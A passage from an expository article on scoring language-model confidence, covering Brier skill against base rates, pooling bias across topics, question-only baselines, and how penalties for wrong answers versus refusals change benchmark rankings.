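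Skill also comes to depend on very few answers. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right. It gives ten of its answers a 50% chance of being correct, and five of those are wrong. It gives every other answer a 99.5% chance. Its skill is 0.24. If it had given one of those five wrong answers 99.5% instead, its skill would have been 0.17.

Grading errors make this worse. A grader that misjudges 3% of answers would mark about 39 of this model's 1,000 answers wrong, and about 30 of those would be right. The skill score would then mostly measure how well the model predicts the grader's mistakes. If the model gets everything right, UNC is zero and skill is undefined.

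Very low accuracy has the same effect. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but its actual success rate was 10.3%. The Brier score was 0.351 and UNC was only 0.092, so its skill was about −2.8. Nearly all of this negative skill comes from the gap between 61.7% and 10.3%. Nobody could have known the 10.3% rate in advance, so it is a harsh baseline, but the model was still overconfident. The test also measures how well a model judges its mathematical ability, not how well it recalls facts.

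Wheatcroft shows that skill scores can be biased in small samples even without extreme base rates. In one example, two systems' forecasts have equally large errors on average, so the skill of one against the other should be zero, but its expected value over N forecasts is −2/(N − 2). That is −0.11 for 20 forecasts and −0.01 for 200. The difference between the two systems' scores doesn't have this bias, and Wheatcroft recommends reporting it instead. For a language model, it makes sense to report both the skill score and the difference, and to give the number of wrong answers when it is small.

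### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private four-choice questions. There were 50 questions in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- Calculations in which a small rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
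- Facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Only word lookup tests factual recall in the usual sense. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that its answer was right. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The researchers compared the Brier scores with 0.1875, the score for guessing. They also published each model's accuracy, so readers can estimate skill against the model's own base rate. The table covers the volunteer and the eight models that gave a usable answer every time.

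| | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill against guessing | Skill against own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
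| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | −0.34 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | −0.96 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini got more questions right, but Opus 4.6's confidence better indicated which of its answers were wrong. The volunteer was less accurate than either model but had the highest skill. Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than honest guessing, but its confidence still contained useful information.

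These skill scores are rough because 200 questions is a small sample and Gemini's Brier score had a standard deviation of 0.012 across the three runs, which alone corresponds to about 0.08 in skill. Some of the skill may also come from recognising the category, since giving 25% for every kiosk question and 95% for every calculation would separate many right answers from wrong ones.

A model that makes mistakes on a four-choice test also cannot reach a skill of 1. Its confidence in its answer should never be below 25%, because it should choose the most likely of the four options. The most informative pattern is therefore to answer some questions correctly with full confidence and guess the rest at 25%. If a is the model's accuracy, this gives an expected Brier score of 0.25(1 − a) and a skill of about 1 − 0.25/a. The maximum skill is 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so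 Claude achieved about two thirds of its maximum and Gemini about 40%.

Newer models can still have negative skill. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how AI agents answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, it gave 123 such answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. If the model had stated 98.5% for each, its skill on these answers would have been −0.17. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more. Across models from six developers, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

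### Recalling past events

Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes of events, provide questions with clear "yes" or "no" answers. The outcomes don't depend on the model being tested, so models that answer the same questions have the same base-rate baseline.

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) asked four models about Polymarket markets that had closed in 2023 or 2024, before the models' training data ended. They told the models to use any memory they had of the event and otherwise to estimate the probabilities.

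| Model | Brier score | UNC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.082 | 0.213 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.102 | 0.211 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.141 | 0.211 | 0.33 |

GPT-5.5's figures cover 993 markets and the others cover 1,150, so its lead over Gemini may be partly due to the difference in questions. The models reported not remembering the outcome for 21% to 33% of the markets, so the scores combine recall with educated guessing. Skill here also includes knowledge of the facts, and a model that remembered every outcome would have a skill of 1. On ConfidenceBench, skill is measured against the model's own accuracy, so knowing more answers does not directly raise it.

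### Predicting future events

KalshiBench, which *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* introduced in December 2025, tests prediction instead of recall. It took 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, all of which were settled after the tested models' training data ended. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of them, so always saying 40% would score 0.24. The study reports that only one of five models beat this reference:

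| Model | Brier score | Reported skill | "No" answers | Probabilities below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 |

The prompt asked for a yes/no answer and then for the probability of "yes", so a model that answers "no" should normally give a probability below 50%. The last two columns show that GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, in which case the benchmark counted "no, with 95% confidence" as a 95% forecast of "yes".

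The study's other figures support this explanation. Events to which GPT-5.2 apparently gave a probability of at least 90% happened only 34% of the time, but its yes/no answers at that level of confidence were right about 72% of the time. Judging from the published tables, treating the percentages as confidence in the answers gives a Brier score of roughly 0.25 and a skill close to zero. GPT-5.2 would still be overconfident, but its skill would be far above −0.8. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show the same mismatch to a lesser extent, so their negative skill scores are also doubtful.

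Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instructions, but its advantage of 0.013 over the reference is also uncertain, because the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.03. KalshiBench therefore doesn't show clearly whether any of these models was better or worse than the base rate.

Li and colleagues used a larger set of Polymarket questions. On markets settled after mid-2025, always giving the base rate scored about 0.216. The four Claude models had skills between 0.11 and 0.15, all significantly better than this baseline. Qwen2.5-32B had a skill of 0.03, which was not significant, and Qwen2.5-7B had a skill of −0.08. The models were given only the question and could not search, so these figures are weak evidence of what a forecasting system with access to news could do.

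Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a skill of 0.33 on past events in the study by Bhaskara and colleagues, but 0.13 on later events in the study by Li and colleagues. The studies used different markets and prompts, so memory may not explain the difference. Li and colleagues also tested the Claude models on markets settled before 2025, which the models could have read about, but didn't tell them to use their memory. The models' Brier scores on these markets were between 0.196 and 0.220, slightly worse than on the later ones.

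## Score question sets that mix easy and hard topics

Comparing a model with a single base rate is fair if the model is about equally accurate throughout the test, but most tests mix topics the model knows well with topics it doesn't. A model can then earn a positive skill score just by being more confident on the topics it knows well, even if its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers within a topic. Meteorologists have the same problem when they pool forecasts from places with different climates.

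### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands. The daily maximum temperature varies at random around an average that is above zero on one island and equally far below zero on the other. The event being forecast is a maximum above zero. Each forecast comes from 100 random draws from the island's own climate, so it contains no information about that day's weather.

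Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and pooled the results. The skill score should have been zero, but it rose as the two climates moved apart. If the averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Always forecasting each island's own percentage gives a Brier score of 0.134. Always forecasting the pooled base rate of 50% gives 0.25, so the skill score is 0.46.

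All of this skill comes from the choice of reference. The chance of a day above zero isn't 50% on either island, so anyone who knows which island is warmer can beat a 50% forecast. AUROC rises too, because most of the days above zero are on the island with the higher forecasts. *Overestimating Forecast Skill Through Improper Application of Verification Metrics* (2006), a conference abstract by Hamill and Juras, describes the effect as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups.

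They also found a large effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day, made for the United States in January and February over 25 years. They used the equitable threat score, which is 0 for random yes/no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they sorted places into six groups by how often such rain fell, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

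### Two ways to correct the score

Hamill and Juras propose two corrections to the Brier skill score. Both first divide the forecasts into subsets with different base rates. Let wₜ be the share of forecasts in subset t, aₜ its base rate and BSₜ its Brier score.

Separate references replace the pooled base rate with each subset's own:

U = Σ wₜaₜ(1 − aₜ)

skill = 1 − BS/U

Averaged skill is the mean of the subsets' skill scores:

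skill = Σ wₜ[1 − BSₜ/(aₜ(1 − aₜ))]

Both methods give zero for the islands, apart from sampling error. In general they differ, because using separate references gives more weight to subsets with base rates near 50%. Hamill and Juras point out that averaging skill may be more intuitive, since two places with equal numbers of forecasts and skills of 0 and 1 get an overall skill of 0.5.

For language models, though, averaged skill can mislead if a topic is very easy. Suppose a model is 60% right on half of the test, with a skill of 0.30. On the other half it is 99% right but always assigns its answers a 90% probability, for a skill of −0.82. Averaging the two skills gives −0.26, while using separate references gives 0.26. Separate references are the safer summary here, and publishing each topic's skill lets readers see where the difference comes from.

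Meteorologists can also choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) similarly measures some forecasts by their departure from the climatological value. An evaluator who writes statements for a model to judge can make half of them true in every topic. This doesn't work for a model's own answers, because the evaluator can't fix the share that are correct without discarding questions based on the results.

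### A model that knows only which topic is hard

Suppose Model E answers 500 questions about capital cities and 500 about the birth years of minor politicians. It gets 90% of the capitals and 30% of the birth years right, and its stated confidence is 90% for each capital and 30% for each birth year.

Model F gets 90% of the capitals and 30% of the birth years right, but its confidence varies within each topic. It gives 95% confidence for 400 of the capitals, of which 380 are right, and 70% for the other 100, of which 70 are right. It gives 60% for 200 of the birth years, of which 120 are right, and 10% for the other 300, of which 30 are right.

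| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, pooled | 0.375 | 0.52 |
| Skill, separate references | 0 | 0.23 |
| Skill, averaged over topics | 0 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, averaged over topics | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Model E's pooled AUROC is high because AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, even across topics. The 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones make 240,000 pairs, and 165,000 of them combine a capital with a birth year. In 157,500 of those, the right answer is the capital, which has the higher confidence. The other 75,000 pairs are within a topic and are all ties, which count as half each and add 37,500. The pooled AUROC is therefore (157,500 + 37,500)/240,000 = 0.81.

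Whether Model E deserves credit for this depends on what the user already knows. A user who has time to check 300 answers but doesn't know which topic is harder would find about 120 errors by picking at random, and about 210 by using Model E's confidence, which means checking birth years. But a user who already distrusts the birth years would find 210 without any confidence figures. Either user would find 270 by using Model F's confidence.

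Clayton's argument that people ought to know their local climate is less convincing here, because islanders can learn their climate by living there, while few users know a chatbot's accuracy on each topic. Model E's confidence is useful to most of them, but it isn't evidence that the model can detect individual mistakes. A developer could provide the same information by publishing a table of accuracy by topic.

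### Reporting skill between and within topics

An evaluator can split pooled skill into the part that such a table would provide and the part that the model's confidence adds to it:

pooled skill = (UNC − U)/UNC + (U − BS)/UNC

Here UNC is calculated over the whole test, and U is the Brier score from always giving the model's accuracy on each topic. Model F gets 0.375 + 0.146 = 0.521, and Model E gets 0.375 + 0 = 0.375. A model that always said 60% would get 0.375 − 0.375 = 0. Its second term is negative because its confidence is less informative than the table. The between-topic part depends only on the model's accuracy by topic, so it doesn't measure how well the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are correct.

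Real question sets can differ enough in difficulty to affect scores. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B got 64% of TriviaQA right, 48% of the biomedical set BioASQ and 22% of MedicalQA. On an equal mix of the three, always giving the model's accuracy on a question's set as the forecast would have a skill of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.69. The model's sequence probabilities had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.69 within the sets, so an evaluator who saw only a pooled AUROC of 0.69 couldn't tell whether it came from forecasts that separated right from wrong answers within each set or from forecasts that only reflected each set's accuracy.

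Hamill and Juras recommend checking that climatology scores zero before trusting any metric. For a language model, the evaluator can replace each stated confidence with the model's accuracy on the question's topic and rerun the scoring code. If the resulting skill is above zero, the score rewards the model for knowing which topics are easy or hard for it.

### Pooled and separate results in recent studies

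Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, show that pooling question sets can change which method looks best. They used a benchmark with four parts, covering audio, images and combinations of the two, and accuracy ranged from about 40% to over 80% across the parts. They asked the model MiniCPM-o 4.5 for the probability that its answer was right and compared this with their own method, which scores how well the model's reasoning steps fit together and match the audio or images.

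| | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, average of the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Their method | 0.650 | 0.660 |

The 0.004 lead in the last column is too small to show that their method is better. But stated probability loses its entire 0.048 lead, which came from higher confidence on the easier parts.

The narrowest possible topic is a single question that the model answers several times. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with five open models on mathematics and science questions, measuring certainty from the model's token probabilities, averaged over each response. The right response had higher certainty than the wrong one in 80% of pairs from different questions and 58% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.80 because nearly all the pairs came from different questions.

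The gap between pooled and within-question figures isn't always that large. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares three detectors of wrong answers in the same way. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, one detector did noticeably worse within questions than when questions were pooled. On another set, the two figures were much closer for all three detectors. Methods that give every answer to a question the same score always have a within-question AUROC of 0.5.

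Within-question AUROC is the right measure for choosing the best of several attempts, but it is too strict as a test of factual reliability because most users see only one answer. If a model's confidence drops because it has never learned a politician's birth year, the low confidence is a useful warning, even if it would be equally low for every guess at that question.

### Predicting correctness from the question alone

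Topic labels don't capture everything that makes a question easy or hard. A question-only baseline can also learn from the wording, the type of answer and how well known the subject is.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. Its input was a representation of the question from a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to know many facts. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets. Besides topic, they identify question type as a shortcut, because guessing gets half of the two-choice questions right. Incomplete answer keys are another, because a classifier can learn which kinds of question the grader tends to misgrade.

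The question-only baseline scored highest, at 0.83, on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions. A probe reading Llama's internal activations scored 0.89 on the same set, so most of its performance could be matched using the question alone. When Seo and colleagues tested on topics absent from the training data, the probe fell to 0.70 and the baseline to 0.58. The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that it did contain some information about the model and that the easier test had partly hidden it.

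Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar pattern with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a question-only classifier and a probe on TriviaQA, then tested both on TriviaQA and on three narrower sets. They also asked the models how likely they were to answer correctly. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

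| Test questions | Question-only classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

On TriviaQA, the question-only classifier beat stated confidence for all six models and the probe for five. On the narrower sets, the probe beat the classifier in 17 of 18 comparisons. The classifier might have done better there if it had been trained on questions about cities or medals, so these results show that the probe transfers better to new topics. They don't show that the text of a question about cities says little about its difficulty. Ghosh and colleagues' text-only classifier matched their probe in most factual settings, which is another reason to include a question-only baseline.

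Comparing two AUROCs doesn't show how much new information a signal adds, because the two predictors may rely on the same information. A better test is to fit a baseline, add the signal and measure the improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports this test with a strong baseline that combined the information available from a model's output. Adding the model's internal activations raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

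*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds question difficulty to the baseline. With difficulty included, activations from early in the model's reasoning helped little in comparing answers across questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

*PARALLAX* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It compares each error detector with a baseline built from text embeddings and flags the result as a possible artefact if their AUROCs differ by less than 0.05. The threshold is arbitrary, and a gap of 0.05 could be due to chance on a small test, but the comparison takes little compute.

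### Defining topics and keeping them large enough

Evaluators should define topics using only what they know before the model answers, such as each question's subject, source, language and format. Defining topics after seeing the results can make within-topic skill look better or worse. In the extreme case, putting all the right answers in one "topic" and all the wrong ones in another would leave no variance within topics to predict.

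Estimates are less certain for topics with few questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested error detectors on 200 TriviaQA questions with two small models that got 6% and 2.5% of them right. With only 5 to 12 right answers in each comparison, the 95% intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. For one model, the best detector scored 0.84 and the next best 0.72, but that difference could have been due to chance.

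The margin of error for an AUROC depends mostly on how many answers are in the rarer category, whether that is right or wrong answers. For an AUROC of 0.75 on 200 questions, the margin is roughly 0.08 if 30 answers are wrong and 0.13 if 10 are.

Using many small topics also biases the split between the two kinds of skill. If an evaluator divides 1,000 questions at random into 50 "topics" of 20, accuracy will differ between them by chance, and the between-topic part will average about 0.05. The within-topic part will be too low by the same amount. Hamill and Juras suggest estimating base rates from independent data where possible, which here means measuring the model's accuracy on each topic with a separate set of questions.

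They also found that using more than six climate groups hardly changed their rain score. An evaluator can do the same check by splitting a few large topics and seeing whether within-topic skill falls. Computing AUROC from all the within-topic pairs together, instead of averaging the topics' AUROCs, keeps a topic with two wrong answers from counting as much as one with 200.

### When users ask a different mix of questions

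Pooled scores also depend on how many questions the test has from each topic. Here Model E answers different mixes of the same two topics:

| Share of capitals | Accuracy | Brier score | Pooled skill | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.198 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.150 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.102 | 0.24 | 0.70 |

The model behaves identically in every row, so its skill with separate references stays at 0 and its AUROC within each topic stays at 0.5. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) makes the same point about different kinds of wrong answer. If a detector finds one kind more easily than another, its overall AUROC changes with how common each kind is, even if its ability to detect each kind stays the same.

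Calibration can also change with the mix of topics. A model that gives 60% for every answer is perfectly calibrated on the equal mix, but only because its 30 points of underconfidence on capitals cancel its 30 points of overconfidence on birth years. If 90% of users' questions are about capitals, its accuracy is 84% and it is underconfident by 24 points. Model E stays calibrated on any mix because it is calibrated within each topic. This is an advantage of matching confidence to each topic's difficulty, and a good reason to report calibration by topic as well as overall.

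An evaluator who knows what users ask about, for example from a sample of real questions, can estimate the score for that mix by weighting each topic's Brier score by its share of real use. Merkle and Hartman describe a weighted version of Murphy's split that gives the matching REL, RES and UNC. A topic that is common in use but rare in the test will have a large weight and few answers, so it is better to collect more questions on it than to rely on the weights.

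Weighting works only if the model does as well on users' questions about a topic as on the test questions. If the test covers the capitals of large countries and users ask about small island states, the estimate will overstate the model's accuracy whatever the weights. Weighting also can't account for topics missing from the test.

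## Score refusals and long answers

A weather service has to issue a forecast every day, even when it is very uncertain, but a language model can decline to answer. The model also determines which facts appear in a long answer. An evaluator therefore has to decide how to score refusals and which statements in a long answer to score.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that under this rule a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than a refusal. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

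"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why models lack some facts. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only memorise it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers who select models by accuracy favour those that guess.

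An updated version of the argument appeared in *Nature*. There, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
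| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy with the ordinary prompt came from refusing to answer.

### A stated penalty for wrong answers

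Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the evaluator will score its answer. The evaluator picks a threshold t and adds an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability c of being right, the expected score for giving it is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

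This is positive only when c is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. (The preprint lists the penalty at 75% as 2, which is a misprint.) A threshold of 0 gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some school examinations do it. Kalai and colleagues extend it by stating the penalty in the prompts of ordinary benchmarks. No single penalty suits every use, so a model that isn't told the penalty may lose points just for assuming a different one. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every threshold.

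In the *Nature* version, they tested how this affects a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree, and if they don't, it says "I don't know". (When the instructions say to always guess, the model picks the better of its two answers instead.) Each cell shows the average score without and with this check:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
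|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer looking only at the first column of scores would reject the check, even though it reduces wrong answers. When the rule is stated, the check helps every model. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A test with stated penalties therefore shows whether a model can adjust its caution, but not how cautious it is by default.

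### From penalties to the Brier score

Choosing a single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but an evaluator can average over all of them. Suppose a model states a confidence c and answers whenever c is above the threshold. Give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), which makes the weights add up to 1 over the range from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 1 point at every threshold below c, so its average score is

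∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at every threshold below c, which gives

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both results fit the formula y − (c − y)². The average over a test is accuracy minus the Brier score.

For example, Model A and Model B from earlier are both right 60% of the time. Model A always gives 60% confidence, while Model B gives 90% for half of its answers, of which 85% are right, and 50% for the rest, of which 35% are right.

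| Threshold | Penalty | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Weighted average over all thresholds | | 0.36 | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 75%, Model A refuses every question, while Model B still answers the ones it is 90% confident about. At 88%, Model B still answers them but loses points, because it is overconfident and only 85% of those answers are right. Each model's weighted average equals 0.60 minus its Brier score, which is 0.24 for Model A and 0.19 for Model B.

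If a model's answer has a probability q of being right and the model reports q, its expected score is q − q(1 − q) = q². The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state an honest confidence. The Brier score alone doesn't encourage choosing the likeliest answer. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error. Its Brier score would also be perfect, but its combined score would be 0, the same as for refusing every question. The combined score can also serve as a reward in training.

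Different weights give different proper scores. If every threshold has equal weight, a right answer with confidence c scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer with 99% confidence then loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier weights.

### What the threshold means to a user

Meteorologists relate forecasts to decisions in a similar way with the cost-loss model, in which a user either pays a cost C for protection against bad weather or risks a larger loss L. Paying for protection makes sense when the probability of bad weather is greater than C/L. This is why a tornado warning can be justified at a much lower probability than a forecast of rain, as Nichols noticed in 1890.

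For a language model, the bad event is a wrong answer, and the protection is checking it. Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and acting on a wrong answer wastes 20. Then C/L is 0.25, so the user should skip the check only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Compared with checking, trusting a right answer saves 5 minutes and trusting a wrong one loses 15, the same 3-to-1 ratio as the penalty at a threshold of 75%. In general, the threshold is t = 1 − C/L.

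The Brier weights correspond to a population of users who all face the same loss and whose values of C/L are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half of these users have a threshold below 50%, so they would act on some answers that are more likely wrong than right. That may be reasonable for someone answering quiz questions but not for someone looking up a drug dose. If an evaluator knows what the model is for, a score at the relevant threshold is more informative than the average. For example, Model B has the better average, but someone with a threshold of 88% would do better to ignore its confidence and check every answer.

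### Benchmarks that give credit for refusing

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall that penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without searching the web. The main score is

100 × (right − wrong) / questions

Refusals and partly correct answers count as 0. This is the stated-penalty rule with a threshold of 50%, although the prompt's instruction to answer only if confident suggests a higher threshold.

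At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8, despite getting 36% of the questions right. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each got 39% right but gave more wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. In an earlier edition, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable, but version 1.1 is harder because it dropped questions that had become too easy.

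The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so the published figures imply a rate of more than 50%. It still leads on the main score because it answers so many questions correctly.

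A higher penalty could change the ranking. At a threshold of 90%, Fable 5.2's current answers would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. Either Gemini model would score higher even if it got only 15% of the questions right. Fable 5.2 might refuse more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty, so this calculation shows only how much the ranking depends on the penalty.

The hallucination rate is a poor measure on its own, because a model can keep it low by refusing nearly all questions that are hard for it, regardless of how much it knows. In the earlier edition, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

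In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes that benchmarks with discrete answers, such as multiple-choice tests, should count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately and publish calibration measures alongside accuracy. Ravikumar also separates refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals for safety reasons. This distinction matters for factual tests because a model that declines a chemistry question on safety grounds may know the answer.

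### Refusals and stated confidence

Stating the penalties also lets researchers check whether a model's decisions match its confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, from January 2026, told models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a right one, and get 0 for refusing. With a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than refusing only above 99% confidence. The models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

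The study then applied the rule for the models, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence was above the threshold. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The scores are averages for penalties of 10 or more, scaled by the size of the penalty.

| Model | Average confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
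|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The study interprets the improvement as a sign that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. It is doubtful that they have such information for these questions. All ten models still scored below zero with the rule applied, so refusing every question would have scored higher. GPT-5-nano comes closest to zero, probably because its confidence was rarely high enough for the rule to keep an answer. The improvement may therefore come mostly from answering fewer questions. The evidence that the models ignored the penalty is much stronger.

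Larger models seem to respond somewhat better. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception. They still didn't refuse enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the consistency check. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, often passing on a bet despite high stated confidence. The two studies also used different questions and prompts, so model size may not explain the difference.

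### Comparing models that refuse different questions

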